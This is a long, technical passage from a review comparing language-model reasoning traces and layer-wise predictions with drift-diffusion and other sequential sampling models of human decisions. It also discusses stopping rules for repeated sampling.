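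The model predicts fast errors on easy questions and slow errors on hard ones. If ability exceeds difficulty, early answers are less accurate than late ones, because a path that lasts longer has had more time to be pulled towards the correct side. If difficulty exceeds ability, the path is pulled towards the wrong side, so late answers are less accurate. The model produces both patterns without the variability between trials that Ratcliff and Rouder had to add.

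On mathematics data from PISA 2018, an international assessment of school students, this model predicted withheld answers nearly as well as the standard hierarchical model, the kind Xu and colleagues adapted. Assuming a specific process therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, and it showed where the account failed. In simulations, lowering the evidence threshold harmed estimates of ability more than halving the length of the test did. A similar effect in language models would make scores at low effort a poor guide to ability, even with many questions. Researchers could compare the two models directly on Xu and colleagues' data, which, like the PISA data, include an answer and a duration for each test taker and question.

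### Long traces and wrong answers

On hard questions, some models write at length and still get the answer wrong, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may violate their assumption of one correlation for all models. Wang measured this pattern in the data that De Varda and colleagues had released. The measure is

d = (mean log duration when wrong − mean log duration when right) / pooled standard deviation

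Duration is response time for people and reasoning tokens for models. A positive d means wrong attempts last longer than right ones. But hard problems take longer and cause more failures, so d can be positive even if right and wrong attempts at any one problem take equally long. Wang therefore also compared attempts at the same problem, using a regression with a separate baseline for each problem. The last two columns of the table give the regression results as ratios of typical durations.

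| Task | d, people | d, reasoning models | Same problem, people | Same problem, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | Successes 27% longer | Failures 26% longer |
| Intuitive judgements | 0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | Successes 11% longer | Failures 39% longer |
| Relational reasoning | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | Successes 52% longer | Successes 36% longer |

The ARC range covers the four models with at least 298 usable answers. The human difference on intuitive judgements could be due to chance. On relational reasoning, the direction of the difference for models depends on the method. When Wang fitted people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, failed model traces came out longer than successful ones. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result is reliable. ARC provides the best evidence that people and models differ.

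Among wrong human attempts on ARC, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 grid edits and the slowest quarter had 79, which suggests that some people gave up quickly while others kept working without success. Failed model traces differed from successful ones in content as well as length. At equal length, failed ARC traces contained more hedges such as "wait" and "hmm", and failed relational reasoning traces repeated more five-word sequences. A model doesn't need to be trained to reason to write more when it is wrong, since DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate trace, also wrote longer outputs for wrong answers on relational reasoning (d = 1.41).

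Wang's result could come from mixing different language models, much as Ratcliff and Rouder's mixture of good and poor trials makes errors slow in a diffusion model. Each language model contributed only one answer per problem, so the same-problem comparison is between different models. Suppose a puzzle is hard for DeepSeek-R1 and easy for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long trace and fails, while gpt-oss-120b writes a short one and succeeds. Failed traces are then longer on that puzzle, although neither model need write more when it is wrong than when it is right. Only repeated samples from one model on one puzzle can show whether its errors are slow.

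The two-boundary model is also a poor fit for ARC. Qwen-QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 puzzles wrong, whereas a diffusion that starts midway and drifts towards the correct boundary is right more than half the time. The solver also has to construct a grid, so there are far more than two possible answers. Modelling this would take either a race model with an accumulator for every grid the solver considers, or a diffusion that drifts towards a wrong answer on most puzzles.

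In the human results on ARC, successful attempts take longer than failed ones on the same puzzle, which is the opposite of slow errors. A race between solving the problem and giving up could explain this. Majumdar and Bhaktha cite a 2014 model by Ranger and Kuhn that treats test answers similarly, with one process for acquiring the knowledge and another for abandoning the attempt. If people often give up early, their failures would be short, and reasoning models would differ by rarely giving up early. Wang interprets the difference similarly, but in terms of the expected progress from further work for people and for models.

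Majumdar and Bhaktha's own model fits the human data less well. It predicts that the extra time taken by successful attempts, compared with failed ones, should shrink as problems get harder. On ARC, however, successful attempts were 14 per cent longer than failed ones in the easiest quarter of puzzles and 38 per cent longer in the hardest.

### Traces without a threshold

A long trace need not mean that evidence was slow to reach a boundary. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) treats each token as a chance to end the reasoning. If hₙ is the probability that token n is the end marker, given everything before it, then

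P(length = n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ₋₁) hₙ

If a trace has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of ending at each token, the average trace has 1,000 tokens, the median has about 690, and one trace in twenty exceeds 3,000. This produces a long right tail, one of the benchmark findings in human response times, without any accumulation of evidence. A constant chance also produces many extremely short traces, which a diffusion process does not, so the short end of the distribution distinguishes the two models better than the tail does. If the chance can change freely from token to token, the formula fits any distribution of lengths, and support for a diffusion model would have to come from predicting which traces end in the right answer.

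The first word of a reasoning trace explains some of the variation in length. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that most traces open with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and that traces opening with "Okay" or "Alright" differ in average length from those opening with "To" or "First". The difference persists when the experimenters force the opening word, so the word itself affects length and doesn't just reflect the problem's difficulty. In a diffusion model, this effect would look like random variation between trials in caution, evidence or non-decision time. Experimenters can remove it by fixing the opening word.

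Much of a trace may also come after the decision. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that models write 760 tokens on average after their answer last changes. A fit that counts all of this text as accumulation will make the model look more cautious than it is. Researchers often treat human non-decision time as nearly constant, but the amount of text after the decision can vary with the question.

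The relation between accuracy and length is better evidence of a diffusion process. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that average length rose and then fell as questions became easier, for all but one combination of model and dataset. A two-boundary diffusion predicts the same shape if the drift rate is negative for the hardest questions, meaning that the evidence systematically misleads. With boundaries at −1 and 1, drift rates of −1, 0 and 1 give accuracies of 12, 50 and 88 per cent and average times of 0.76, 1 and 0.76, so decisions take longest when the evidence favours neither answer. The finding is still ambiguous, because the same curve would appear if models stopped early on questions they had no idea how to solve.

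### Drift by another name

Two papers that mention drift and diffusion with language models may look like the missing fit. Neither estimates how cautious a model is.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-like Translation Strategy*, built a translation program called Thinker-DDM. The program gets one translation from Microsoft Translator and one from GPT-3.5, and a separate model scores the quality of each. The difference between the scores is the drift. The program then generates up to seven more translations with GPT-3.5, each using a prompt based on a theory of translation, and adds each one's score advantage over Microsoft's version to a running total. The boundaries for this total start at 0.05 and −0.05 and shrink by 18 per cent after every prompt. If the total reaches the lower boundary, the program returns Microsoft's translation. Otherwise, it returns the highest-scoring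 candidate.

Suppose GPT-3.5 starts 0.01 ahead. The first prompt yields a translation 0.02 better than Microsoft's, which brings the total to 0.03, still below the new boundary of 0.041. The second adds 0.01, which brings the total to 0.04. The boundary has now shrunk to 0.034, so the program stops. Psychologists would call the initial "drift" of 0.01 a starting point, and the "diffusion" is new evidence rather than noise. The program beat its baselines on most language pairs and scored almost as well as a version that always generated every candidate. This is a useful result about a stopping rule, but Na and colleagues chose the boundaries and their rate of shrinkage by hand, so they, not GPT-3.5, determined how cautious the program was.

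Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, did fit parameters to data from language models. They recorded the final layer's internal numbers at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight open models. They reduced these numbers to 40 dimensions, which kept about half of the variation, and modelled the movement from one sentence to the next as

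dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

Here h is the internal state, Z is one of four hidden regimes, and the drift μ is the predictable part of the movement in that regime. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down, combining results or getting stuck in a loop. On new traces, the model explained 68 per cent of the variance in the next state, compared with 51 per cent for a single linear rule. These figures measure how well the current state predicts the next one, which it would do to some extent even in a random walk with no drift.

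Carson and Reisizadeh's drift differs from a drift rate because it is a direction in a 40-dimensional space, with no axis for answer A against answer B. They trained the model to reproduce the path, not to predict the answer, and it has no boundary at which the path ends. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) uses a similar equation, whose drift is a "semantic velocity field" that drives logical deduction. An equation with drift and noise terms can describe almost anything that moves irregularly, from share prices to particles in water. It is a model of decisions only when parts of it correspond to the options and to the point at which the process stops.

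### What a decisive fit would need

A convincing test would start with a two-option task whose difficulty can be set in small steps, such as deciding which of two letters appears more often in a list. It would sample many traces from one model on each question, at a fixed temperature above zero. According to *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), human experiments typically collect tens to hundreds of trials per condition. The number of errors matters as much as the total, because error times help distinguish rival models. A set of 200 traces contains about ten errors at 95 per cent accuracy and about forty at 80 per cent. Each level of difficulty also needs several questions, or the quirks of one question could be mistaken for an effect of difficulty.

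The experimenter would then vary difficulty, which should affect the drift rate, effort, which should affect the boundary, and base rate, which should affect the starting point. Ratcliff and McKoon used the same manipulations on their students, except that they told the students to be fast or accurate instead of changing an effort setting. The table shows what the standard formulas predict for each manipulation, starting from a drift rate of 1, a boundary of 1 and an unbiased starting point.

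| Change | Effect in the diffusion model | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.76 |
| Harder question | Drift rate falls to 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| More caution | Boundary widens to 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Correct option likelier beforehand | Start moves halfway to the correct boundary | 97% | 0.44 |
| Wordier style | Every step takes twice as many tokens | 88% | 1.52 |

Caution and a helpful base rate raise accuracy by almost the same amount, but caution lengthens decision time while the base rate shortens it. Adding 0.76 units of explanation to every trace would raise the mean length to 1.52, the same as in the wordier style, but would not increase the spread of lengths.

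Three levels of difficulty, two of effort and three base rates give 18 conditions. At 200 traces per condition, that is 3,600 traces per language model. If each manipulation affects only its own parameter, three drift rates, two boundaries, three starting points and one non-decision time should describe all 18 conditions. Fitting every condition separately would use 72 parameters. If the nine-parameter version fits the data nearly as well, that would be strong evidence for the sequential sampling model. The evidence would be weaker if the drift rates had to change with effort.

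Effort is the hardest of the three to manipulate. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) used reasoning effort as a counterpart of the time pressure and forced delay in experiments on people. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that a reasoning budget controls a model less directly than you would expect from the interface, so it measured the tokens that models actually used. Hu and Wang had the same problem, as their effort settings barely changed the traces. A test of the boundary should first confirm that the setting changes reasoning length on the chosen task. The base rate also needs care, because a model can treat a stated base rate as another fact to reason about, which would change the drift rate instead of the starting point.

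Before fitting real traces, researchers should check that the method can recover known parameters by simulating choices and lengths from chosen drift rates, boundaries and starting points, fitting the simulated data, and comparing the estimates with the values they chose. *CogFormer* includes this check for several families of sequential sampling models. The simulations should also include text after the decision, because a method that recovers the boundary without such text may fail when hundreds of irrelevant tokens follow each choice.

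The models compared should include some without a threshold. One could assume that the end marker appears at random, which could explain the lengths, and use a separate formula for accuracy. Latency-Response Theory could fit both accuracy and length statistically. Brown and Heathcote's linear ballistic accumulator would attribute the randomness to variation between traces instead of noise within them. Another option is a mixture of two methods, a short one that often fails and a long one that usually works. Flexible models tend to look best on the data used to fit them, so researchers should compare how well the models predict conditions left out of the fit. For example, a diffusion model fitted to easy questions at both effort levels and hard questions at low effort already implies the accuracy and lengths for hard questions at high effort.

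A poor fit would not by itself show that language models differ from people, because the diffusion model sometimes fits people's choices poorly too. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, fitted a diffusion model to 199,157 choices between gambles by 1,388 people in 14 datasets. The model predicts faster choices when the preference is stronger, but the strength of this pattern varied considerably across datasets. The fit was satisfactory when people chose between two lotteries that each had several possible prizes, but rather poor when they chose between simple lotteries or decided whether to accept a gamble.

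Even where the diffusion model described response times badly, its estimates of people's attitudes to risk largely matched those from a model that ignored response times. Sensible preference estimates for a language model would therefore do little to show that it accumulates evidence to a boundary. To support that claim, the predicted reasoning lengths also have to match the observed ones, for right and wrong answers separately.

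## Whether an answer builds up gradually or appears suddenly

In sequential sampling models, support for an answer grows bit by bit before the choice. If a language model decides this way, its preference for its final answer should strengthen gradually across its layers or its reasoning trace, with some fluctuation from noise. The alternative is a step, in which the model has no settled preference for a while and then moves almost all the way to its final answer within a single layer or sentence.

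### How averages hide steps

An average over many decisions cannot show which of the two happens. Suppose that confidence in the final answer stays at p₀ until some moment, which differs from trace to trace, and then jumps to p₁. If F(t) is the share of traces that have jumped by time t, then

average confidence at t = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) F(t)

The average of traces that jump from 0 to 1 shows only when the jumps occur. If ten traces jump at different times, one in each tenth of their length, the average climbs steadily from 0 to 1, although no single trace is ever in between.

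Steps and gradual rises look different in single traces. When the average is 0.5, five of the ten stepping traces are at 0 and five are at 1, while ten gradually rising traces would all be near 0.5. Averaging can smooth out steps, but it cannot turn gradual rises into a sudden jump, so a sharp jump in an average means that many cases jump at the same point.

Neuroscientists have argued over this problem since 2015. In monkeys that judge moving dots, the average firing of certain neurons in the parietal cortex rises steadily during a decision, and researchers commonly took this as a sign of accumulating evidence. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, instead fitted gradual and stepping models to single trials and found that stepping better described about three quarters of the neurons. Zylberberg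 and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause*, questioned the data and the comparison. Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment* that the criticisms addressed claims they had not made. Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking*, gave the gradual model a more flexible form. It then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did, but often with so much noise that it was harder to distinguish from stepping.

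Whether activity seems to build up gradually or suddenly may also depend on what researchers record. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* found two brain areas with similar average activity in the dot task but different dynamics on single trials. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* points out that the activity of single neurons can change in sudden steps while that of the whole population rises gradually. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* recorded hundreds of neurons at once, and a weighted sum of their activity showed drift and diffusion within individual decisions. Researchers who study an open language model can record every internal number without error, but they still have to choose which numbers to treat as the evidence.

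### Reading an answer from the middle layers

The usual choice is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle layer:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the list of numbers at the final position after layer l, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix that turns the result into one logit per token. The formula gives the model's actual output at the last layer, and at an earlier layer it gives the answer the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

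The remaining layers still contribute. A middle layer may already hold the answer in a form that the output step cannot read, so the answer seems to appear suddenly when a later layer converts it. To address this, the tuned lens trains a small translator for each layer to predict the final output. But the translator learns to predict what later layers will do, so it can output an answer the model has not yet computed. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) therefore preferred the plain logit lens.

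Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found the clearest sudden change across layers. They gave four open models 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and ranked the four option letters by their logits at every layer. They averaged the rank of the model's final choice at each layer, then looked for the layer where this average improved most. The table shows accuracy around that layer on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

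| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

In Qwen, the average rank of the chosen option fell in one layer from 2.42, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.01. Nearly every question must have switched at that layer, because averaging could not have produced such a jump. The other three models changed less abruptly and kept improving afterwards. On the hardest test, which has graduate-level questions, the jumps were only 6 to 16 percentage points.

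A sudden jump towards an answer is a poor measure of decision time if it happens at the same layer for every question. In Qwen, the jump happened at layer 25 on all four tests. In both Qwen and Llama, the layer did not change whether a question had three, four or five options, whereas people usually take longer to decide when there are more options.

The step may also be a change of format. Most of the accuracies before it were near chance, but this shows only that the model had not yet ranked the letters A to D usefully. It could have been building up the content of the answer over many layers and then converted it into a letter at layer 25. The label experiments are consistent with this. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on a science test rose from 27 to 57 per cent at layer 25 and only later reached 77. With letters, it had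 risen from 31 to 70 and ended at 72. The decision about the science was presumably the same in both cases, so at least part of the abruptness comes from the labels.

Curth and colleagues avoided option letters and varied the difficulty in controlled steps. Their models completed short family stories. In an easy one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to say what Elizabeth is to Michael. The hardest stories chained ten relations. In all the models, which ranged from 117 million to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens showed family words with high probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers.

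In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for every story length. In some of the largest, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it emerged several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Accumulation across layers would produce this difference between easy and hard stories if the hard ones had a lower drift rate. But a chain of ten relations also requires more operations than a chain of two, so a program that works through the chain without accumulating evidence would need more layers for hard stories too. Curth and colleagues attribute the lack of such an effect in earlier studies to looser definitions of difficulty and to averaging over many tokens.

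Support for the right answer sometimes fell in later layers. On stories with ten relations, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 per cent accuracy at a middle layer but fell back to 10 per cent at the last, where its top choice was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on. Whatever the cause, the last layers do more than add to the support built up in earlier ones.

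Curth and colleagues also used a method that does not depend on the lens. They changed one relation in a story, then copied the internal numbers for a single word from the original story into the altered one. If this restores the original answer, those numbers carry the relevant information at that layer. Most models began to pass information from the changed relation to later words at an earlier layer in longer stories than in shorter ones. When they retrained GPT-2 and Pythia models in full on the stories, the models produced correct answers at later layers for harder stories, but lost their general language ability. Light retraining preserved that ability, and the answers then emerged at similar layers for all story lengths.

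### Layers and human response times

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested whether the course of a forward pass predicts how people respond. They applied the logit lens to 18 language models, from GPT-2 to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and used a similar method on two vision models. The six tasks included naming capitals, sorting animals into categories and judging syllogisms. Some items had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for the capital of Illinois.

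At each layer, they took the log odds of the right answer over the wrong one. One of their measures is the point at which the model switches to the right answer for good. Another is a change-of-mind score. If the log odds fall to −3 at some layer and end at +2, the score is 3, and if the wrong answer never leads, it is 0. Items with a tempting wrong answer mostly scored higher on both measures, except on the change-of-mind score for syllogisms and a task on gender stereotypes. On questions about capitals, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B on average leaned towards the tempting city in the middle layers and towards the capital later. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and the largest Llama favoured the capital.

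This detour fits neither a simple step nor a plain diffusion. If every item went straight from indifference to the right answer, the average could not dip towards the wrong one. In a drift-diffusion model with a constant drift rate, the evidence can cross to the wrong side by chance, but the model does not predict that this happens regularly.

For many combinations of model, task and measure, the layer measures improved predictions of human accuracy and response time over those from the model's final output alone. Hu, Lepori and Franke report the improvements as Bayes factors, which indicate how strongly the data favour including a measure, not how many milliseconds it explains. Many other combinations explained almost none of the variation between items, and larger models were not consistently better predictors.

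A study of reading times gives effect sizes. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) used the tuned lens on ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models to follow the surprisal of each word, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, from layer to layer. They summarised each word by its resolution depth:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

where sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i and vᵢ is the position of that layer between 0 (the bottom) and 1 (the top). In a model with four layers, a surprisal that goes 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 gives D = 0.5, and one that goes 10, 10, 10, 4, 2 gives 0.69.

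In eight collections of reading data with 81,957 words, people spent longer on words with a high D, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words with a low D. For GPT-2 models and a set of news articles, an increase of one standard deviation in D went with 0.6 to 1.3 per cent more time on the word itself and 1.1 to 1.6 per cent more on the next. Adding D to the regression improved its predictions by 0.26 thousandths of a log-likelihood unit per word (p = 0.001), or 2.1 per cent of the improvement from surprisal. The effect depends heavily on the text. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight collections as a sample of possible ones, the average gain fell to 0.07 thousandths (p = 0.37). The gain was more consistent when they compared D with a version computed from shuffled layers (0.23 thousandths, p = 0.016).

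D measures where a prediction changes, not how abruptly. A change spread evenly over the layers gives 0.5, and so does a single jump at the middle layer. Two other analyses are relevant to abruptness. The layer with the largest single drop in surprisal, the closest measure here to a moment of commitment, added nothing to predictions of reading time (0.01, p = 0.38). The shape of the change also added nothing beyond D across all the texts together, although it did in one collection. A gradual process would explain why the average position of the change predicts reading time better than the largest drop, but the evidence is weak because the effect is tiny and reading a word is not a choice between options. Another problem is that, according to Riccio and Maturo, the tuned lens's developers now describe its released translators as severely undertrained.

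### Forcing an answer partway through a trace

Researchers can follow a reasoning trace in a similar way. They cut it off partway through, then add the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase that makes the model answer immediately, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They use the probability the model then gives to an answer as its confidence at that point. Repeating this with longer and longer parts of the trace yields a confidence trajectory.

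Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, did this at every tenth of the trace for three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42 per cent with no trace to 49–73 per cent with the full trace. It rose fastest in the last 40 per cent of the trace. Confidence in the final answer also rose.

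These gains came from what the traces contained. The original traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points on the two tests that Ballon and colleagues used. Replacing them with random tokens of the same length changed accuracy by 4 points at most, and traces from other questions mostly lowered it. Shuffling the original tokens reduced the gain to between 0.3 and 11 points. The steps therefore carried evidence about the question, as accumulation requires. But the smooth curves are averages over questions, and sudden jumps at different moments on different questions would produce them equally well.

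In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the shape of the confidence curve depends on the model's training. Their questions came mostly from commonsense and analytical tests. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces changed their initial answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary chat models and 24 per cent for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The chat models' average curves were mostly flat, as were many of the curves for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, confidence often rose sharply near the end, frequently at the last step.

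That late rise remains after averaging, so many traces must have jumped at about the same point. Lewis-Lim and colleagues infer that these models needed the whole trace to reach their answer. A less interesting explanation is that the last step often states the answer, so the model only has to copy it. Removing sentences that state an answer before forcing the model to answer would show which explanation is right.

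In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured confidence within single traces by forcing an answer after every sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, confidence after each sentence clustered at the levels measured with no trace and with the full trace, the two-peaked pattern expected if confidence rises in a step. In 3,119 traces, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was a median of 4.6 times as large as the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It is a position in the text, unlike the boundary of a diffusion model, which is an amount of evidence.

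This commitment point varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Confidence then stayed high until the end, even though the models kept starting sentences with "wait" or "but" about as often as before.

This result may not hold for reasoning in general, because Scalena and colleagues dropped traces if the model was already right without them or if the full trace raised confidence by less than 0.5. Most of the flat curves that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found would have failed this test. The filter requires a large rise in confidence but doesn't require it to happen in one sentence, so the abruptness is a real finding about the remaining traces.

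A diffusion model accumulates log odds, and converting these to probability also makes a steady rise look like a jump. If the log odds of the final answer are −10, −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10 after successive sentences, the probabilities for the middle four are 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998. The largest rise in probability is 6.5 times the second largest, although each sentence adds 4 to the log odds. A steady gain of about 3.4 in log odds per sentence can produce the observed ratio of 4.6.

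Even so, such a gain would take the answer from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about three sentences. If the gain continued at that rate over the first ten sentences of a trace, the answer would have to start at odds of one in several hundred trillion. The commitment in these traces may therefore take a few sentences rather than one, but it is not spread over the whole trace at a constant rate. Plotting log odds instead of probabilities would show how much of the rise comes before the visible jump.

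### What a jump could mean

Forced-answer confidence can rise suddenly even if evidence accumulates gradually, provided the accumulated evidence does not affect forced answers until it reaches a boundary. In the plain drift-diffusion model, by contrast, an early forced response already reflects the evidence so far, so partial evidence should produce partial confidence. If a language model accumulated evidence in the hidden way, its activations would lean towards an answer before its forced answers did.

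The jump in confidence may instead mark the end of a calculation. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them. If it cannot do the multiplication in one forward pass, its confidence in 408 will be low until it has both products and high afterwards. This process does not involve weighing noisy evidence for 408 against evidence for other numbers.

Forced answering can also create or move a jump. As Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, the added phrase makes the model answer when it might have continued reasoning. If it had to answer after calculating the first product, it might give 340, which would look like an earlier answer that it later revised. They report something similar in Gemma, which often produced intermediate values such as 21 before reaching an answer of 70. The format of the trace can also affect the answer. Ballon and colleagues found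 that 27 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces contained a command for drawing a box around the answer. This biased the model towards option A, and its accuracy dropped when they supplied the last tenth of the trace.

The most useful comparison is between forcing an answer and letting the model continue. From a given point in a trace, a researcher can run the model to the end many times and count how often it reaches each answer. In a diffusion with s = 1 and a current total of x, the probability of ending at the correct boundary is

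P = (1 − exp(−2v(x + a))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

With a drift rate of 0.5 and boundaries at 1 and −1, this gives a 46 per cent chance of ending correctly when the total is −0.5, 73 per cent at 0 and 90 per cent at 0.5. The share of runs that end correctly should therefore rise and fall over the course of the trace. In the multiplication, almost every run ends at 408 from the start of the trace onwards, even at points where a forced answer would be wrong. The table lists this test with three others.

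| Test | Hidden accumulation | Finished calculation | Product of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the words that force an answer | The jump stays in place | The jump stays in place | The jump moves or shrinks |
| Continue freely from points before the jump | The share of runs that reach the final answer drifts, then approaches 1 | The share is high as soon as the model has a reliable method | The share changes at a different point from the forced answer |
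| Read the activations before the jump | A graded signal grows and predicts when the jump will come | Intermediate results are readable, the answer is not | The answer is readable well before the jump |
| Alter a number before the jump | The jump comes slightly earlier or later | The answer changes to match the new number | No clear prediction |

Researchers have run parts of these tests. Ballon and colleagues tried other stopping prompts and got similar average curves, which suggests that wording alone doesn't explain the averages, though it could still explain single traces. They also gave stronger models the first fifth of a trace whose forced answer was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the stronger models were right in 21 to 34 per cent of these cases when they had to answer immediately, and in 43 to 68 per cent when they could continue. A forced answer can therefore greatly understate how likely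 a model is to answer correctly if it continues. The missing test is to repeat this with a model's own traces, many times from each point.

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the commitment point, and in 95 per cent when they changed 20 per cent of those after it. This is consistent with the model calculating its answer from the earlier numbers, but they recorded only whether the answer changed, not whether it changed to the value that the new numbers imply.

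They also trained probes to tell from the activations whether a model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe signalled a final answer too early in only 6 per cent of traces. A hidden total could still have grown before the jump without setting off the probe, because the probe was trained on labels that change at the jump itself and so learned to ignore earlier signs. A probe trained to predict how many sentences remain before the jump would be a better test of gradual growth.

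In mathematics, an answer that appears suddenly is most plausibly the result of a finished calculation. Different traces for the same problem tended to pass through the same temporary answers, with a median overlap of 0.71, as they would if those answers were intermediate results of a shared method. Gradual accumulation is more plausible for questions of judgment, where several considerations point in different directions. However, most of the published trajectories for these questions are averages, which can look gradual even if the answer appears suddenly in each run.

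### Text written after the commitment

When a model settles on an answer early and keeps writing, the length of its reasoning overstates its decision time. The earlier finding that models write an average of 760 tokens after their answer last changes also suggested this. The problem is worse because models differ in how early they settle. If Gemma and gpt-oss-20b each write 1,000 tokens, Gemma may have settled on its answer after 130 to 230 tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 430 to 680.

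If both models decided by diffusion, fitting a diffusion model to their accuracy and total length in tokens would overstate Gemma's boundary by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8 and gpt-oss-20b's by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. This is because the estimated boundary grows with the square root of the token count when accuracy is fixed.

In some cases the model may decide before the trace begins. The reasoning models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied kept their initial answer 76 per cent of the time. QwQ-32B's confidence shifted noticeably during traces that left its answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer does not prove that nothing happened during the trace. But where confidence is flat from the start, the model made its choice in the forward pass before the trace, and the number of tokens does not measure how long the choice took.

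The text after the commitment point may still be useful. When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the numbers in it, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so it still affects the answer. The comparison with the earlier text was also uneven. When they altered numbers before the commitment point, they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to correct the errors. A check that almost always confirms the answer will appear to have little effect on average, even if it occasionally catches a mistake.

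The number of tokens up to the commitment point is a better candidate for decision time than the full length of the trace. Measuring it still depends on forced answering, and Scalena and colleagues could use it only where the first token of an answer distinguishes that answer from others. An answer of 49 and a guess of 420 can both begin with the token "4", and such clashes affected 57 per cent of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

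Even if this time could be measured cleanly, it might require a different model. Ratcliff and Rouder suggested that a long human decision is a series of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 look similar. The median trace was 252 tokens long when there was no temporary answer before the final one, 366 with one, 488 with two or three, and 893 with four or more. To model such traces, one would need to estimate how many attempts a problem takes and how likely each is to succeed, instead of the drift rate estimated in a diffusion model. On the AIME problems, though, the number of temporary answers did not reliably predict length, because some problems required much more writing than others.

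## When to stop reasoning or sampling

A program that runs a language model can accumulate evidence whether or not the model does so internally. Engineers write such programs to save computation. They choose the stopping threshold themselves, so the theory of sequential tests applies by design.

Most of these programs build on self-consistency, a method that asks a model the same question many times and returns the most frequent answer. It relies on the idea that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones reach different answers. Users typically draw 40 or 64 samples per question, but many questions need far fewer, and a stopping rule can avoid drawing the rest.

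### A lead of four

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and each sample is evidence about which answer the model gives more often. The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here that the model answers A 70 per cent of the time and that it answers A 30 per cent of the time. Each A adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log odds, and each B subtracts the same amount. If sampling stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 for either hypothesis, the limit is ln(19), or 2.94. A lead of three gives 2.54 and a lead of four gives 3.39, so the program stops when one answer leads by four.

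If the true rate is 0.7, the chance that the commoner answer wins and the average number of samples are

P = 1 / (1 + (3/7)⁴) = 0.97

N = 4 × (2P − 1) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 9.3

N is the average final lead divided by the average change in the lead per sample. A majority vote with a fixed sample size would need 19 samples to be right as often.

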